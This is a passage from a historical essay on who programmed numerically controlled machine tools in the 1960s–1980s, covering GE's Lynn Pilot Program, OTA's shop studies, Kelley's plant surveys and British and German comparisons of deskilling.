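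The higher grade did not solve the production problems. Managers judged machine use by "tape time", the share of working time in which the tape controlled the machine, and wanted it to reach 80 percent. Operators learned to defeat the measure by running a program for rough cuts on a part that needed only finishing, which could stretch a 20-minute job to an hour and a half. Managers also suspected them of using the overrides to hold down output. One engineer drew up a plan to lock the controls, but the plant never carried it out.

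Some operators responded to the pressure by doing only what their job formally required. They no longer cleaned lint from the tape readers or helped diagnose faults, and some did not step in to prevent a crash. Building 74, which had the most advanced equipment, had the highest scrap rate and the lowest productivity in the works. Noble gives no figures for either, and he reports causes besides the conflict: programmers with little experience of machining, maintenance workers who did not know electronics, and poor scheduling.

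By 1968 the engine business had 52 NC machines, which had cost over $5 million, and planned to double the number. A team of managers studied the trouble and concluded that the company had designed the operators' jobs badly. The team thought operators had no reason to care about the result because managers treated them as button-pushers.

### What the operators could decide

The Pilot Program began that fall with seven lathes, 21 operators on three shifts, and three leaders whom the company chose. The operators were volunteers, admitted in order of seniority. They received a 10 percent bonus, paid classes in NC, and flexible lunch breaks. Shifts overlapped by 18 minutes so operators could hand over the work. At about the same time, the company was ending piecework (payment by output) for about 120 other workers, and it presented the bonus partly as a step toward a new pay system.

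Management deliberately left the operators' duties open. The operators soon began correcting tapes with the programmers, repairing fixtures, inspecting parts, correcting the planners' instructions and working out new cutting paths. They had already done some of this work informally, but now the company recognized it and paid for it.

Programmers still wrote the part programs. The operators asked for a full course on NC, but the company's classes did not teach them to write or edit programs. The union opposed letting operators take over the work of maintenance staff or of planners, who had their own union.

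In June 1970, after pressure from the union and the program's own manager, Austin De Groat, the company gave the group more authority. It removed the manager of shop operations from the area. The leaders scheduled and assigned the work. The operators kept the production records and could refuse bad parts from the department that did the rough cuts, but they refused to discipline one another.

| | Before the program | June 1970 to early 1974 | From spring 1974 |
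|---|---|---|---|
| Write the part program | Programmers | Programmers | Programmers |
| Find and correct its errors | Programmers, with informal help from operators | Operators and programmers | Operators with planners, under a foreman |
| Assign the work | Foremen | Leaders | Foremen |
| Set lunch breaks | Management | Operators | Management |
| Pay | R-19 | R-19 plus 10 or 16 percent | The same, with the bonus ending by 1979 |

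### Output, scrap and machine use

In March 1969 the program's managers interviewed workers and supervisors about the first six months. Some managers said productivity and quality were up, while others said quality was "lousy" and the machines were no busier. That September a national strike stopped the program for 101 days. Supervisors ran the machines in the meantime, and the operators came back to a quarter of a million dollars' worth of parts that needed reworking.

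According to Noble, output and machine use rose and losses from bad parts fell soon after the operators gained wider powers in June 1970. The only supporting figure is De Groat's estimate of a $190,000 net saving for 1970. But De Groat also told his superior in February 1971 that the new arrangement had made operators happier without making them significantly more productive. He was the program's strongest supporter in management, so his admission is stronger evidence than the same complaint from a foreman who feared for his job.

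In 1971 the company extended the program to all of the roughly 60 people in the NC area. The original members now received a 16 percent bonus and the newcomers 10 percent. In June 1972 R. D. Grimes, a General Motors vice president who visited the program, reported less scrap, fewer rejected parts and no grievances. He added that the managers knew costs had improved but could not prove it, because nobody had established a baseline and the products had since changed. A month later General Electric told the union that it saw no significant fall in labor cost, no better use of the machines and no change in quality.

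To support this, the company compared members of the program with other operators making the same parts over the same period. The comparison sensibly allowed for changes in the products, but it still measured machine use by tape time. Suppose a part takes 12 minutes to cut and another 12 to load and measure, so tape time is 50 percent of the job. If the operators find a path that cuts the part in 9 minutes, the whole job takes 21 minutes instead of 24. Output rises by about 14 percent, yet tape time falls to 43 percent, so the kind of improvement the operators were making could appear as a loss. Tape time could also fall because machines really were idle, and the union had no data of its own to show which had happened.

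In March 1974 one manager estimated that the program cost $800,000 a year and had done little more than remove the need for a foreman and reduce scrap for a while. Spread over 60 people, that is more than $13,000 each. A 16 percent bonus would reach that amount only on annual pay of over $83,000, so the estimate must have included much more than the bonus, but Noble gives no breakdown. Every financial figure on the program, favorable or not, came from General Electric's managers. The union had asked at the start for data on scrap and idle machines, and the company had said none was available.

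### Why management ended it

Corporate headquarters had disliked the bonus from the start because it did not fit the company's pay structure. In May 1971 Don Sorenson, who managed employee relations there, asked what it would mean in the long run to delegate management's responsibilities to hourly workers, "especially in a unionized plant". He also asked whether the company was paying too much. Headquarters worried more as interest spread. In August 1972 fifty operators of conventional lathes at Lynn petitioned to join the program, and union locals at other General Electric plants were asking about it. When the *Christian Science Monitor* asked whether a whole plant could run itself, executives in New York confronted a Lynn manager with the article.

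In March 1974 the company announced that it would withdraw. A new plant manager agreed to a further trial, but with foremen on every shift and fixed lunch breaks. By summer the managers reported worse results on all their measures. One manager told the operators to stop their machines and sweep the floor but forgot to tell them when to finish, so they swept all day. Early in 1975 researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed an outside study, which General Electric refused. The company gave formal notice in February, and an agreement in April returned everyone to R-19 and phased out the bonus over four years.

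Noble concludes that General Electric knowingly sacrificed profitable production to keep control. This is right only if the program was profitable and the managers knew it. Noble says only that he believes the program was profitable, and his main evidence is that the company could afterwards bring in two foremen and a scheduler without adding to its indirect staff. He also cites a General Foods plant in Topeka, Kansas, where similar self-managing teams saved $1 million a year and headquarters still ended the scheme. The Topeka case shows that a company could abandon a profitable program, but it doesn't establish that General Electric did so.

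Sorenson's memo is better evidence, because he wrote it while the program was growing and put the question of authority first. But authority and cost are hard to separate here. One union official estimated that 20 to 40 percent of the plant's workers were paid at R-19, so a permanent bonus for the NC operators could have led many others to make expensive claims. Headquarters evidently saw a threat to its control and its wage bill, and the company turned down the one offer of an independent study that might have shown whether the program was worth the money.

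### One plant and its historian

This one plant is enough to show that NC lathes did not need a foreman standing over them or operators who only pressed buttons. The case cannot show that giving operators more authority raises output, because the company also changed their pay and training and gave them far more attention. The first operators to join were volunteers with seniority. The program also drew some of the best machinists away from the department that did the rough cuts, where the work then got worse, so part of any gain in the program may have been matched by a loss in that department.

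When the foremen returned in 1974, the old problems came back, but this is not a clean second test of operator control. The operators knew by then that the company wanted to end the program, and that alone could explain why they stopped cooperating.

Noble was also committed to a theory that the case supports. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) had argued that the social relations of production determine a technology twice, first when managers and engineers design it and again through "the shop-floor struggles between classes". In *Automation Madness*, an interview with Shorrock and Selvaggio (1984), he urged workers at several General Electric plants to join together and refuse particular systems. His sympathies show in his interpretation. For example, the operators played pranks after the foremen returned, and he treats these as expressions of rage. But he also prints De Groat's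 doubts and the managers' complaints, so readers can use his own evidence to disagree with him.

*Guess Who's Stealing Your Dinner* (Emspak, 1981), a second account from the same union local, confirms part of the outcome. Emspak was a machinist at General Electric's plant in Wilmington, Massachusetts, and a member of Local 201's executive board. NC operators were still in grade R-19, but they had lost piecework, which usually paid 25 to 50 percent more than the daily rate. In one shop, nine machinists ran five conventional machines in April 1977. Three years later, seven people ran five machines, two of them NC lathes, and produced about twice as much. Programming had moved to offices that were usually outside the union. Emspak does not discuss the Pilot Program, so his account does not show whether it paid off.

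### The machinists' bill of rights

Local 201 had no contractual right to information about new equipment. Emspak reports that on October 30, 1980, the company told the union that a robot would arrive the following Monday, although it had studied the plan for a year. The local asked for a delay and for terms that included no layoffs, protected earnings during retraining, and a share of the gains from higher productivity. The company agreed to wait until the two sides had met.

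A different union, the International Association of Machinists, wanted Congress to write such protections into national labor law. Its president, William Winpisinger, had told a House subcommittee in July 1981 that the new technology was replacing machinists with low-skilled operators and a few specialists. The union's ten-article *Workers' Technology Bill of Rights* (1983) would have required employers to share productivity gains with workers, retrain anyone the machines displaced and pay a tax on equipment that caused unemployment. It would also have barred employers from using the technology to monitor individuals at their machines. Article VII gave workers, through their unions, "an absolute right to participate" in every stage of management's decisions about new technology and work processes. No article said that machinists should write part programs, but Article VII would have let their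 unions take part in deciding who did.

Congress did not enact the bill, and the union gave it to its locals as a bargaining guide. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported in *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984) that one California company had ignored a request for retraining taken from the list. Clauses on technology were becoming more common in American contracts, but they mainly provided advance notice and training to help workers adjust to decisions employers had already made. OTA did find an aircraft manufacturer that had agreed not to discipline employees based on data from a system that monitored 66 NC machines, but operators there said supervisors could still use the information informally.

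Noble told Shorrock and Selvaggio that the bill of rights was "great" but feared that the union, which was losing half its members, would not survive long enough to use it. Later contracts adopted some of its weaker provisions. *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) collected examples of contracts going back to the 1940s and found that the right they most often gave unions over new technology was advance notice. Some contracts also set up joint committees, but many of these could only advise. A machinists' union contract from 2012 required the employer to negotiate new technology with the union through a joint process, which is closer to what Article VII demanded.

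## What operators did and knew in shops that had switched

The Pilot Program at Lynn showed what NC operators could do when a company gave them more authority. To learn what the work was like under more ordinary management, researchers for OTA's 1984 report visited seven small metalworking shops in Connecticut, for no more than a day each, and three large manufacturers, including an aircraft company, for three to eight days each.

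OTA picked the small shops because they had many NC machines for their size. It did not try to find typical cases or take a random sample. A manager or foreman in these shops usually chose whom the researchers interviewed, and some interviews took place in the president's office. Only 15 of the 35 people interviewed there were machinists or operators. At the aircraft company, the unions chose the workers, and the researchers met most of them in groups. An owner might avoid sending an unhappy employee and a union might avoid sending a contented one, so the two sets of answers could be biased in opposite directions.

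### Seven small shops

The seven Connecticut shops ranged from 10 to 200 employees. Six did machining and one made sheet-metal parts. They worked under contract for other companies, mainly in aerospace, electronics and defense, typically in batches of 50 to 500 parts.

The owners bought NC partly for technical reasons. It made complex parts easier to machine, every part in a batch came out the same, and the shop needed fewer fixtures. They also wanted more control over the shop, by which they largely meant predictability. If they knew how long a job would take, they could bid more accurately and promise a reliable delivery date. And they had trouble finding qualified machinists. One owner said he used to spend "half my life on my hands and knees" begging skilled workers to stay. He called them prima donnas who refused to work nights or Saturdays, and NC had made him less dependent on them.

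All the owners said NC let them run their machines productively with less skilled people than conventional machines required. But most of them still found highly skilled workers useful, and most managers and machinists thought a good NC operator should first train on conventional machines. OTA could not tell why they thought so. They may have believed that people learn less about metal on an NC machine, or they may have been thinking of how shops trained NC operators, often on a single machine and without teaching them to plan or set up a job.

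The deskilling the owners described was a fall in the average skill of a workforce. Their testimony is credible because they had done the hiring, but OTA did not measure anyone's skill or compare the staff before and after the change.

Workers with less experience, or whose experience was mostly on NC machines, preferred NC. Highly skilled workers with long experience of conventional machines disliked it unless they had become involved in programming. OTA thought that taking decisions away from the person at the machine could reduce quality. It helps to guarantee a minimum standard, but it also wastes the ingenuity that might have produced a better part.

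OTA identified four changes that would improve the work from the shop-floor workers' point of view. Operators would program their own machines, except when a program was so complex that it needed hours of concentration away from the noise. Machinists watching a program run would have more freedom to edit it. Shops would teach machinists to program, partly by giving them turns in the programming department. Machinists would also get substantial training on conventional machines and return to them occasionally for variety.

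Each of these changes was already being tried on a small scale in at least one of the seven shops, so they were technically possible. OTA expected owners to resist them beyond a certain point because they would mean giving up central control.

Letting operators write programs would not necessarily end their boredom. Researchers at the University of Manchester were planning software that would let an operator program a group of linked machines by making the first batch of parts. Skeptics objected that unless the parts changed often, the operator would be no better off after that batch. The long cut alone would take more than four hours for 250 of the steel pins described earlier, and a machinist who had written the program would still have to stand there while it ran. The periodic return to conventional machines may have been as important as the programming, at least in shops with long runs.

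### The aircraft plant

The West Coast aircraft company employed 630 people in its NC machine shop. Programmers made many of the decisions that machinists had once made, but operators still controlled the speeds and feeds.

OTA concluded that the job still required skill, but operators now had to supervise the machine alertly instead of constantly handling it. They had to know enough to recognize trouble and be ready to act, but they had little to do while the cut went well and found it hard to stay interested. OTA considered the removal of all but the most routine programming from the shop floor a major reason for the boredom operators reported.

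Operators also depended more on other people. One said that work on a conventional machine was mostly between the machinist and the machine, whereas NC work also involved programmers, planners and the people who supplied the tools. A failure by any of them could stop the job. Supervisors had a similar problem, and one had to negotiate more with programmers and fixture designers. Adler proposed a wider idea of skill that would include such coordination. But depending on others can also mean waiting for them to fix a problem that a machinist would once have solved alone.

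The operators at the aircraft company complained most loudly about training. The company ran courses after hours, but the operators said these did not cover what their own machines could do. One compared it to taking the pilot of a DC-3, a propeller plane from the 1930s, over to a 747 and telling him to get the most out of it. The operators believed they could make better parts if they knew more about the equipment. If they were right, the job could have used more skill than the company was helping them develop.

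Aircraft parts have to be precise and safe, so the company had better reasons than most to control the process centrally, but safety does not explain why it taught its operators so little about their machines.

Electricians' jobs changed too. At the agricultural equipment company that OTA visited, electricians maintained machines linked into a larger computer-controlled system. One said, "This new technology is scary as hell, but I love it." Most thought that finding a fault took more skill than before, although the repair was often easier because it meant replacing a circuit board.

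### Machinists who also programmed

Gilbert Zicklin reached a different conclusion from OTA's in *Numerical Control Machining and the Issue of Deskilling* (1987). He interviewed machinists who had worked with both conventional and NC machines and found no support for the claim that NC had deskilled them. These machinists could compare the two kinds of work from experience, which is an advantage over asking owners. But his sample left out anyone hired straight onto NC, and those were the workers the Connecticut owners meant when they talked about needing less skill. OTA's experienced machinists mostly said whether they liked NC, and people can dislike a job that still requires all their skill.

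Martin and Beach tested what 30 machinists, eight operators and seven engineers could do. The machinists had all set up machines and made parts from drawings. Ten of them had never programmed a CNC machine, nine had written between 5 and 25 programs, and eleven had written at least 100. The operators ran machines that other people had set up. The engineers had each written at least 50 programs, but five of them had never made a part on a machine.

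Each person studied the drawing of a cylindrical electrical connector, about an inch across, with holes, grooves and a thread. They explained what they would think about before starting, planned the order of the operations, and then adapted the plan to make a similar connector. Next they wrote instructions for cutting the thread and for the operation before it, in code if they could program and in plain English otherwise. Those who knew CNC also divided a program into groups of lines that seemed to belong together. Finally, everyone tried to explain two faults a colleague might bring to them, a broken drill and a part with the wrong dimensions.

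The groups differed most clearly at the start of the planning task. The table shows the percentage of each group's responses that had certain features. A response can count in more than one row, so the columns do not add up to 100.

| What the response did | Operators | Machinists with no CNC programs | Machinists with 5–25 programs | Machinists with 100 or more | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
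| Connected one consideration to another | 21 | 28 | 20 | 57 | 39 |
| Named a specific step | 16 | 32 | 24 | 9 | 4 |
| Mentioned the material | 5 | 0 | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| Mentioned cost or efficiency | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 19 |

Machinists who had never programmed tended to begin with practical steps, such as mounting the cams, the shaped disks that guide the tools on some conventional machines. Experienced programmers more often explained how one choice affected another, such as how the metal determined which cutting tools they needed. Martin and Beach did not think the other machinists were ignorant of these connections, since their answers often assumed them. They suggested that writing programs gets people into the habit of stating such connections.

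Experienced programmers also kept closer to the order of operations when they described the work. Martin and Beach compared five of them with five machinists who had never programmed, counting how often each jumped ahead to a later operation or back to an earlier one. The programmers averaged 1.2 jumps and the others 2.6. One programmer made two-thirds of the jumps in his group, so the typical difference may have been larger, but ten people are too few to be sure.

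The engineers had the opposite weakness. They discussed general principles of planning, but none listed the practical steps for making this connector. Martin and Beach concluded that the engineers were not really planning the part. An expert then judged the code without knowing who had written each program. The most experienced machinists averaged 1.5 syntax errors, the engineers 2.5 and the less experienced machinists 2.75. The engineers wrote fluently but left out practical details that a program needs to work. About two-thirds of the machinists who had never programmed could write instructions in English that were nearly as specific as code. Five of the eight operators could not or would not attempt the task.

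The results on faults were less clear. For the broken drill, every group except the operators mostly gave mechanical explanations, such as metal chips clogging the hole, although a missing line of code could also have broken the drill. For the wrong dimensions, people with CNC experience mainly blamed the program, while the other machinists tended to blame the position of the tool. But Martin and Beach had told people without CNC experience to imagine a conventional machine, which has no program to blame, so this last difference is weak evidence about how the groups think.

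Martin and Beach concluded that experienced CNC machinists kept their practical knowledge and combined it with the symbolic knowledge they needed for programming. This is some evidence that individual machinists gained skill, at least those who were allowed to program. It is weak evidence that programming caused the difference between machinists who had programmed and those who hadn't, partly because the researchers devised their measures after collecting the answers. The groups also differed in schooling. Eight of the ten machinists who had never programmed had started work without a high school diploma, compared with three of the eleven most experienced programmers. The programmers had also more often chosen the trade deliberately or followed a relative into it.

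The operators had much less opportunity to learn. They did no programming or planning at work, and most expected to be in the same job in five years. Only 24 percent of all the participants said that an employer had paid for their courses. The experienced programmers had gained some standing as well as knowledge. Engineers came to them for advice, and they did not go to their supervisors when they needed help. But they worried about the future of the trade, and some feared that machinists' knowledge would eventually disappear because people would only have to push buttons.

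### What carried over at the carmaker

Hungwe's dissertation looked more closely at what happens to a machinist's knowledge when the machine changes. King Beach supervised it, so it is not fully independent of the 1992 study, but it relied on watching people work instead of testing them. Hungwe found that some knowledge carried over unchanged. On both kinds of machine, machinists judged a cut by its sound and the color of the chips. Other knowledge had to take a new form, as when a machinist who used to drill a hole by turning a wheel wrote a line of code to do it. Some of the knowledge needed was entirely new. Dan's graphics system first produced code in an intermediate language that machinists on the shop floor never saw, so their experience did not help them understand it.

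Mark's switch from feel to formula in cutting threads shows how this could affect one person. When he checked the programmed feed for a thread with 16 turns to the inch, he got 158.75, but the program said 6. His trainer, Matt, explained that the formula gave millimeters per minute and the program used inches. Dividing by 25.4 gives

158.75 / 25.4 = 6.25 inches a minute,

which is close to the programmer's figure. Ed, a programmer with 37 years in the trade, added that he usually multiplied the result by 0.9, because the holder that grips the tap tends to stretch. The formula did not include this correction.

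Mark had been an operator for about ten years without using the formula, because the programmers had always put the feed into the program for him. His job had therefore required less knowledge than if he had written the programs himself. But he had kept his feel for threading by hand, and he began to learn the calculation as soon as his job called for it. Hungwe objects to calling such a person "downskilled", since there is no good reason to assume that people's abilities shrink when their job demands less. He did observe frustration in people whose abilities exceeded their work.

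The machinists thought of themselves as craftsmen, which to them meant working precisely, planning difficult jobs, getting their hands dirty and taking responsibility for a part from start to finish. CNC work made it hard to combine all of these. Programmers had challenging work but did not cut metal, which was done by operators who often followed someone else's plan. Some machinists were beginning to take pride in what the team produced instead. Even the programmers still saw the finished part, not the program, as the product of their work.

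All fully trained machinists in the shop received the same pay, so their preferences had little to do with wages. Some liked conventional work best, while Matt was glad to be an operator. His version of the job was demanding because he tested and edited new programs and trained other people. Tom, the apprentice, preferred conventional machining but wanted to learn the graphics system because it would make him more employable.

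Some of the repetition at the carmaker came from larger batches rather than from CNC. Chuck, a supervisor, recalled that the shop used to make between six and a dozen engine blocks to test a new design, but now made as many as 400 because of stricter quality demands. A machinist cutting 400 identical blocks on a conventional machine would also have found the work repetitive, though he would probably have been less idle. Nobody in OTA's cases separated the effect of batch size from that of the machine, so larger batches may also have caused some of the boredom that OTA reported.

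Managers at the carmaker were interested in giving the routine running of CNC machines to less skilled workers, but the union was likely to oppose this as a loss of work. The trained machinists in Hungwe's study therefore held some jobs that a shop without a union might have given to someone with a few months' training. The frustration he found arose partly because the union protected these jobs.

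### Kuttner and Fallows

In December 1984, The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He was responding to the journalist James Fallows's review of Noble's *Forces of Production*. Kuttner argued that Noble had studied the wrong shops. He conceded that aerospace companies separated programming from cutting, but said they had fewer than 10 percent of the NC machines in use. About 90 percent were in job shops, according to an estimate he attributed to the machine-tool builders' association. In the tool and die business, 90 percent of companies had fewer than 50 employees.

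Kuttner also said that job shops had adopted NC because it suited batches of between 50 and 2,000 simple parts, such as a plate with dozens of precisely placed holes. Larger batches justified a special machine, and skilled handwork was still profitable for smaller ones. He had never seen a shop switch to NC successfully unless an experienced machinist was in control. That machinist now planned the whole process in the abstract before cutting any metal, which Kuttner called "the opposite of deskilling (from bee to architect)". The comparison comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect first builds the structure in imagination.

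Fallows accepted that NC could make small shops more flexible, and he too doubted Noble's suggestion that automation almost always deskills workers. But he disputed Kuttner's figures. A 1983 survey by the trade magazine *American Machinist* found that plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of all machine tools and 60 percent of NC equipment. Fallows noted that a large plant may contain several job shops, which could explain part of the gap between the two estimates, although Kuttner had said he meant small companies. The smallest plants were increasing their share of NC machines, so Fallows thought Kuttner's description might become more representative.

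Fallows's figures are better evidence of where the machines were, because they come from a survey he identified, which classified plants by size. Neither set of figures shows who wrote the programs, since a large plant could let its machinists program, as the carmaker did, and a small one could employ a separate programmer.

OTA's Connecticut shops help check Kuttner's account because they were the kind of business he described. Four of the seven had fewer than 50 employees, and their batches were within his range. Yet their owners said that NC let them manage with less skill. The two accounts could both be true of a shop where one experienced machinist was in charge of the programs and several less skilled people loaded the machines. The machinist's job would require more skill than before, while the average skill in the shop may have fallen.

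Kuttner also believed that the balance of power had not really shifted, because the person on the shop floor still controlled the process. But control over the cutting does not necessarily give workers much power over their employer. In *Work and power in post-Fordist production*, a study of four machine shops from the 1990s, Sweet concluded that workers had lost power mainly because owners could exploit their fear of losing their jobs. Sweet doubted that giving workers more craft skill would restore that power under the market conditions of the time.

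Much of the disagreement about operators' skill arises because the studies describe different people. The owners OTA interviewed described their staff as a whole, the aircraft operators described a job without programming, and Martin and Beach described people who had learned to program. Zicklin's finding is harder to reconcile with OTA's, because both interviewed machinists who knew the conventional work well. The difference would make sense if more of Zicklin's machinists had a hand in programming, since programming also divided the experienced machinists in Connecticut. Finding out how many operators had the chance to program requires surveys of many more shops.

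## Which shops let machinists write programs

Maryellen Kelley's *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) examines how plants that let blue-collar workers write programs differed from plants that did not. It uses a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at American manufacturing plants in 21 industries. The survey sampled plants at random within each size class so that large and small ones were both well represented. The results are therefore a better guide to American industry than OTA's visits to seven hand-picked shops, although they depend on what managers reported.

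In 1986 Kelley reviewed case studies from several countries, including her own, and found no overriding pattern of deskilling, but little evidence of a general rise in skill either. She sorted managers' policies into three types. One was scientific management, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's method of taking planning away from the worker. The other two, which she called "technocentric" and "worker-centered" participation, gave workers some part in the decisions. But case studies of a few shops cannot show which influences matter most, because the shops differ in so many ways at once.

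With the survey, Kelley could test four groups of factors together. The first was technical and economic, such as the kind of equipment and the market for the product. The second was the plant's internal labor market, meaning its own rules for filling and grading jobs. The third was the institutions that govern relations between managers and workers, such as unions. The fourth was the organization, including the size of the plant and of the firm that owned it.

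She used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. Suppose one in four plants of some type lets its workers program, so the odds are 1 to 3. A factor that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 3, which raises the share to two plants in five.

Small plants that belonged to small firms tended to give blue-collar workers the most scope to write programs, whatever the technical and economic conditions. Technology and the product market alone therefore did not determine who programmed. Kelley noted that this pattern contradicted the theory of segmented labor markets, in which large firms offer training and prospects and small firms offer mostly dead-end jobs.

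Small plants probably let machinists write programs partly because they have trouble keeping a specialist programmer busy. *The Impact of New Technology on Job Design and Work Organisation* (Burnes, 1985) describes a family firm in South Yorkshire, England, where writing a lathe program took three or four hours and cutting a part took about 30 minutes. A batch of 10 parts took 5 hours to cut. If every batch needed a new program, every 5 hours of cutting would require about 3.5 hours of programming, and the operator could do much of it while the machine ran. A batch of 1,000 would run for 500 hours on one program. The operator would then program too rarely to stay in practice, while one person in an office could write programs for dozens of machines.

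Batch size is probably not the whole explanation, since Kelley's result held after she allowed for economic conditions. A small firm also has fewer departments that can claim the programming. The works director of the Yorkshire firm said it was too small for rigid areas of responsibility, so "you've just got to muck in where it's needed".

Kelley's finding gives some support to Kuttner, the tool-shop president who said that NC succeeded in small shops only with a machinist in control. But many small shops, which were among the employers most likely to let machinists write programs, had no NC machines. In 1988 Kelley and her Harvard colleagues reported that only 11 percent of the machine tools in American metalworking were computer-controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged*. A similar Japanese study had found 30 percent in 1985. Kelley warned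 that small manufacturers in particular had to modernize.

### Whether it paid

Kelley's *Productivity and Information Technology* (1994) used survey data from 584 plants to examine what made machining efficient. Her model accounted for the product, the type of machine, the scale of production, the amount of custom work, labor policies and how the plant organized its work. Programmable machines had a significant advantage over conventional ones. The advantage grew with experience and with the chances to learn from large volumes and frequent product changes.

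The plants that used programmable machines most efficiently had more machines per worker and let production workers do more of the programming. Unionized plants were also significantly more efficient than non-union ones.

This finding casts some doubt on the view that employers gain by separating programming from the shop floor. If the separation usually made production more efficient, Kelley should have found the opposite pattern. But machinists who program may also cost more per hour, so an employer could lose some efficiency by dividing the job and still increase profit by saving on wages, as Babbage's argument predicts.

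The correlation also does not prove that a plant would improve if it moved programming to the shop floor. Managers may let only experienced machinists program. If those machinists take 10 minutes over a part and inexperienced ones take 12, whoever writes the program, plants with shop-floor programming will take about 17 percent less time per part even though the programming has saved no time. Kelley's statistical controls account only for the differences she measured. Plants that already run well may also have more time to teach their operators to program.

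A better test would move programming to the shop floor in some plants, leave it in the office in similar ones, and change nothing else. General Electric's Pilot Program at Lynn changed pay, training and supervision at the same time. One company in Burnes's study reorganized its CNC section in 1984 to give setter-operators more skilled work and fewer boring tasks, but they became less satisfied and the section became less efficient. Managers had imposed the change without consulting them and had not left enough time for training. Giving workers more skilled work can therefore fail because of how managers introduce the change.

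A high ratio of machines to workers does not require shop-floor programming either. Burnes retells a case study by a senior manager named Black of his own firm, a British company with 2,500 employees. Its 26 CNC machines did the work of 104 conventional ones, and each machinist ran two machines for the same pay as before. A new staff department wrote the programs, and Black thought that this had deskilled the operators. He said management's aims included taking control of production away from machinists, as well as lower costs, better quality and a faster response to the market.

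The result for unions has several possible explanations. *"Employee Involvement" Plans* quotes Kelley and the economist Bennett Harrison, who suggested that arguing and bargaining between managers and workers in a unionized plant may help productivity. An operator with union backing may be more willing to report bad programs. But high union wages could also push managers to use less labor, and the least efficient unionized plants may have closed before the survey, leaving only the better ones to compare.

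Kelley (1996) argued in *Participative Bureaucracy and Productivity in the Machined Products Sector* that employee groups in older, larger organizations gave people a chance to reexamine routines and adopt shortcuts that workers had found on their own. An operator in such a group may influence how the office writes programs without writing any. This gives the operator less authority than programming the machine would, but it may be easier to obtain in a large plant.

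### Britain and West Germany

If the machine or the market determined who wrote the programs, similar plants in different countries should have divided the work in similar ways. *Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (Sorge et al., 1983) tested this in six British and six West German companies, chosen by plant size and batch size.

According to Burnes's summary of the book, larger plants and plants with larger batches divided the work more in both countries. But British companies tended to give programming to staff specialists, and even split planning and programming between different groups of specialists. They did this even in small firms with short production runs. In the German companies, operators, foremen, planners and production engineers shared these tasks, the line between office and shop floor was less clear, and there was more shop-floor programming. This was true even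 of large German plants with long runs.

Twelve companies are too few to give reliable national averages. Sorge and colleagues also attributed part of the difference to national traditions of organizing work. That explanation is partly circular unless one can say what kept the traditions going.

The contrast with Britain should not be exaggerated, because German companies also gave programming to the planning office when NC arrived. Years later, it was still fairly rare for German operators to do all the programming at the machine. But German employers mostly put skilled workers on CNC machines even when someone else wrote the programs. They reasoned that metal never behaves entirely as planned, so a programmed machine still needs someone with a feel for the material. A German operator could therefore have a more skilled job than a British one without writing any programs.

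British practice also varied widely. Burnes describes two aerospace suppliers that made small batches of complex parts. In the larger one, which had over 1,000 employees, specialists wrote the programs, setters set up the machines, and operators were "machine minders". In the smaller one, which had 150 employees and more than 40 CNC machines, operators set up the machines, proved the programs and sometimes wrote them. Staff programmers concentrated on the longer and more complex jobs.

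A single company could contain nearly the whole range of arrangements. In a British machine-tool firm that Barry Wilkinson studied, one CNC operator did everything from programming to loading. Operators on three other machines did about 60 percent of their own programming, and the operator of a fifth rarely programmed but often proved the programs. How much operators programmed depended largely on what they wanted, and foremen and middle managers supported them. The staff programmers thought they should do all the programming. New senior managers agreed, and were considering turning the existing operators into setters and bringing in less skilled people to run the machines.

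### Nine companies in South Yorkshire

Burnes studied nine engineering companies around Sheffield in the early 1980s. The number of CNC machines in Britain had risen from 9,725 in 1976 to 25,802 in 1982, so many managers were deciding for the first time how to staff them. Burnes lists five ways of dividing the work, taken from a 1984 article he wrote with Toby Wall and other colleagues.

| Write the program | Prove it | Set up the machine | Run it |
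|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Setter | Setter | Operator |
| Programmer | Programmer | Operator | Operator |
| Setter | Setter | Setter | Operator |
| Programmer | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

A setter who writes and tests programs has a skilled job, but the operator may be left with little to do except load the machine. Shop-floor programming can therefore create a division between setters and operators almost as sharp as the one office programming creates between shop-floor workers and office staff.

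The companies rarely chose one arrangement and kept it. The family firm bought its first CNC lathe in 1975 for £60,000. Four skilled turners were about to retire, and the technical director expected the machine to replace them all. He wanted an operator who could set it up, prove the programs and perhaps write them. For four years he could not find or keep one, and five or six operators came and went. Meanwhile, the director wrote the programs himself from another site five or ten minutes away. The foreman said the director would do things very quickly, tell the operator everything was fine, and leave.

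In 1979 the firm hired a machinist who had used NC before. He more or less taught himself to run the CNC lathe and was soon writing its programs. For a time, he both programmed and operated the machine, as the director had wanted. The firm bought two more machines in 1980, and he programmed all three while other people took over most of the operating. He now had an interest in keeping the programming to himself, and he persuaded the director to support him. The firm had separated programming from most of the operating without setting out to deskill anyone.

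Individuals could also change how the work was divided. In a medium-sized company, a new programmer did not want to set up machines, so the operators took over the setting and their jobs became more skilled. In one of the large companies, the supervisors had received little CNC training and felt threatened by a setter who knew more than they did. They campaigned to have a production engineer put in charge of the machines instead. This moved control from the shop floor to the office without giving the supervisors any more authority.

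One managing director, who came close to Braverman's picture of an employer, wanted to use CNC to deskill and control his workers. He ran into technical difficulties, and so many workers left that he could not run the machines without letting those who remained do some of the programming. Workers had this power because they could quit, even though unemployment in South Yorkshire was high at the time.

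In most of the nine companies, programming gradually moved toward the office. Burnes attributes this mainly to the lasting influence of Taylor's ideas, but he also found many decisions that served someone's status or fitted the existing departments. He thought some managers were so "dazzled" by new technology that they hardly asked whether they needed it. The division of work also depended on the product. Engineers were keenest to reduce the skill in shop-floor jobs where the company made simple parts in large batches, and complex parts usually required more from the operator.

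His evidence only partly answers one of Adler's objections to Noble. It shows that managers often gave more weight to control and status than to cost when they divided the work, at least in companies that were performing badly. It does not show that such companies could survive long against better-run competitors. Several of the nine had been losing money or cutting jobs before they bought their machines.

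### Apprentices, engineers and works councils

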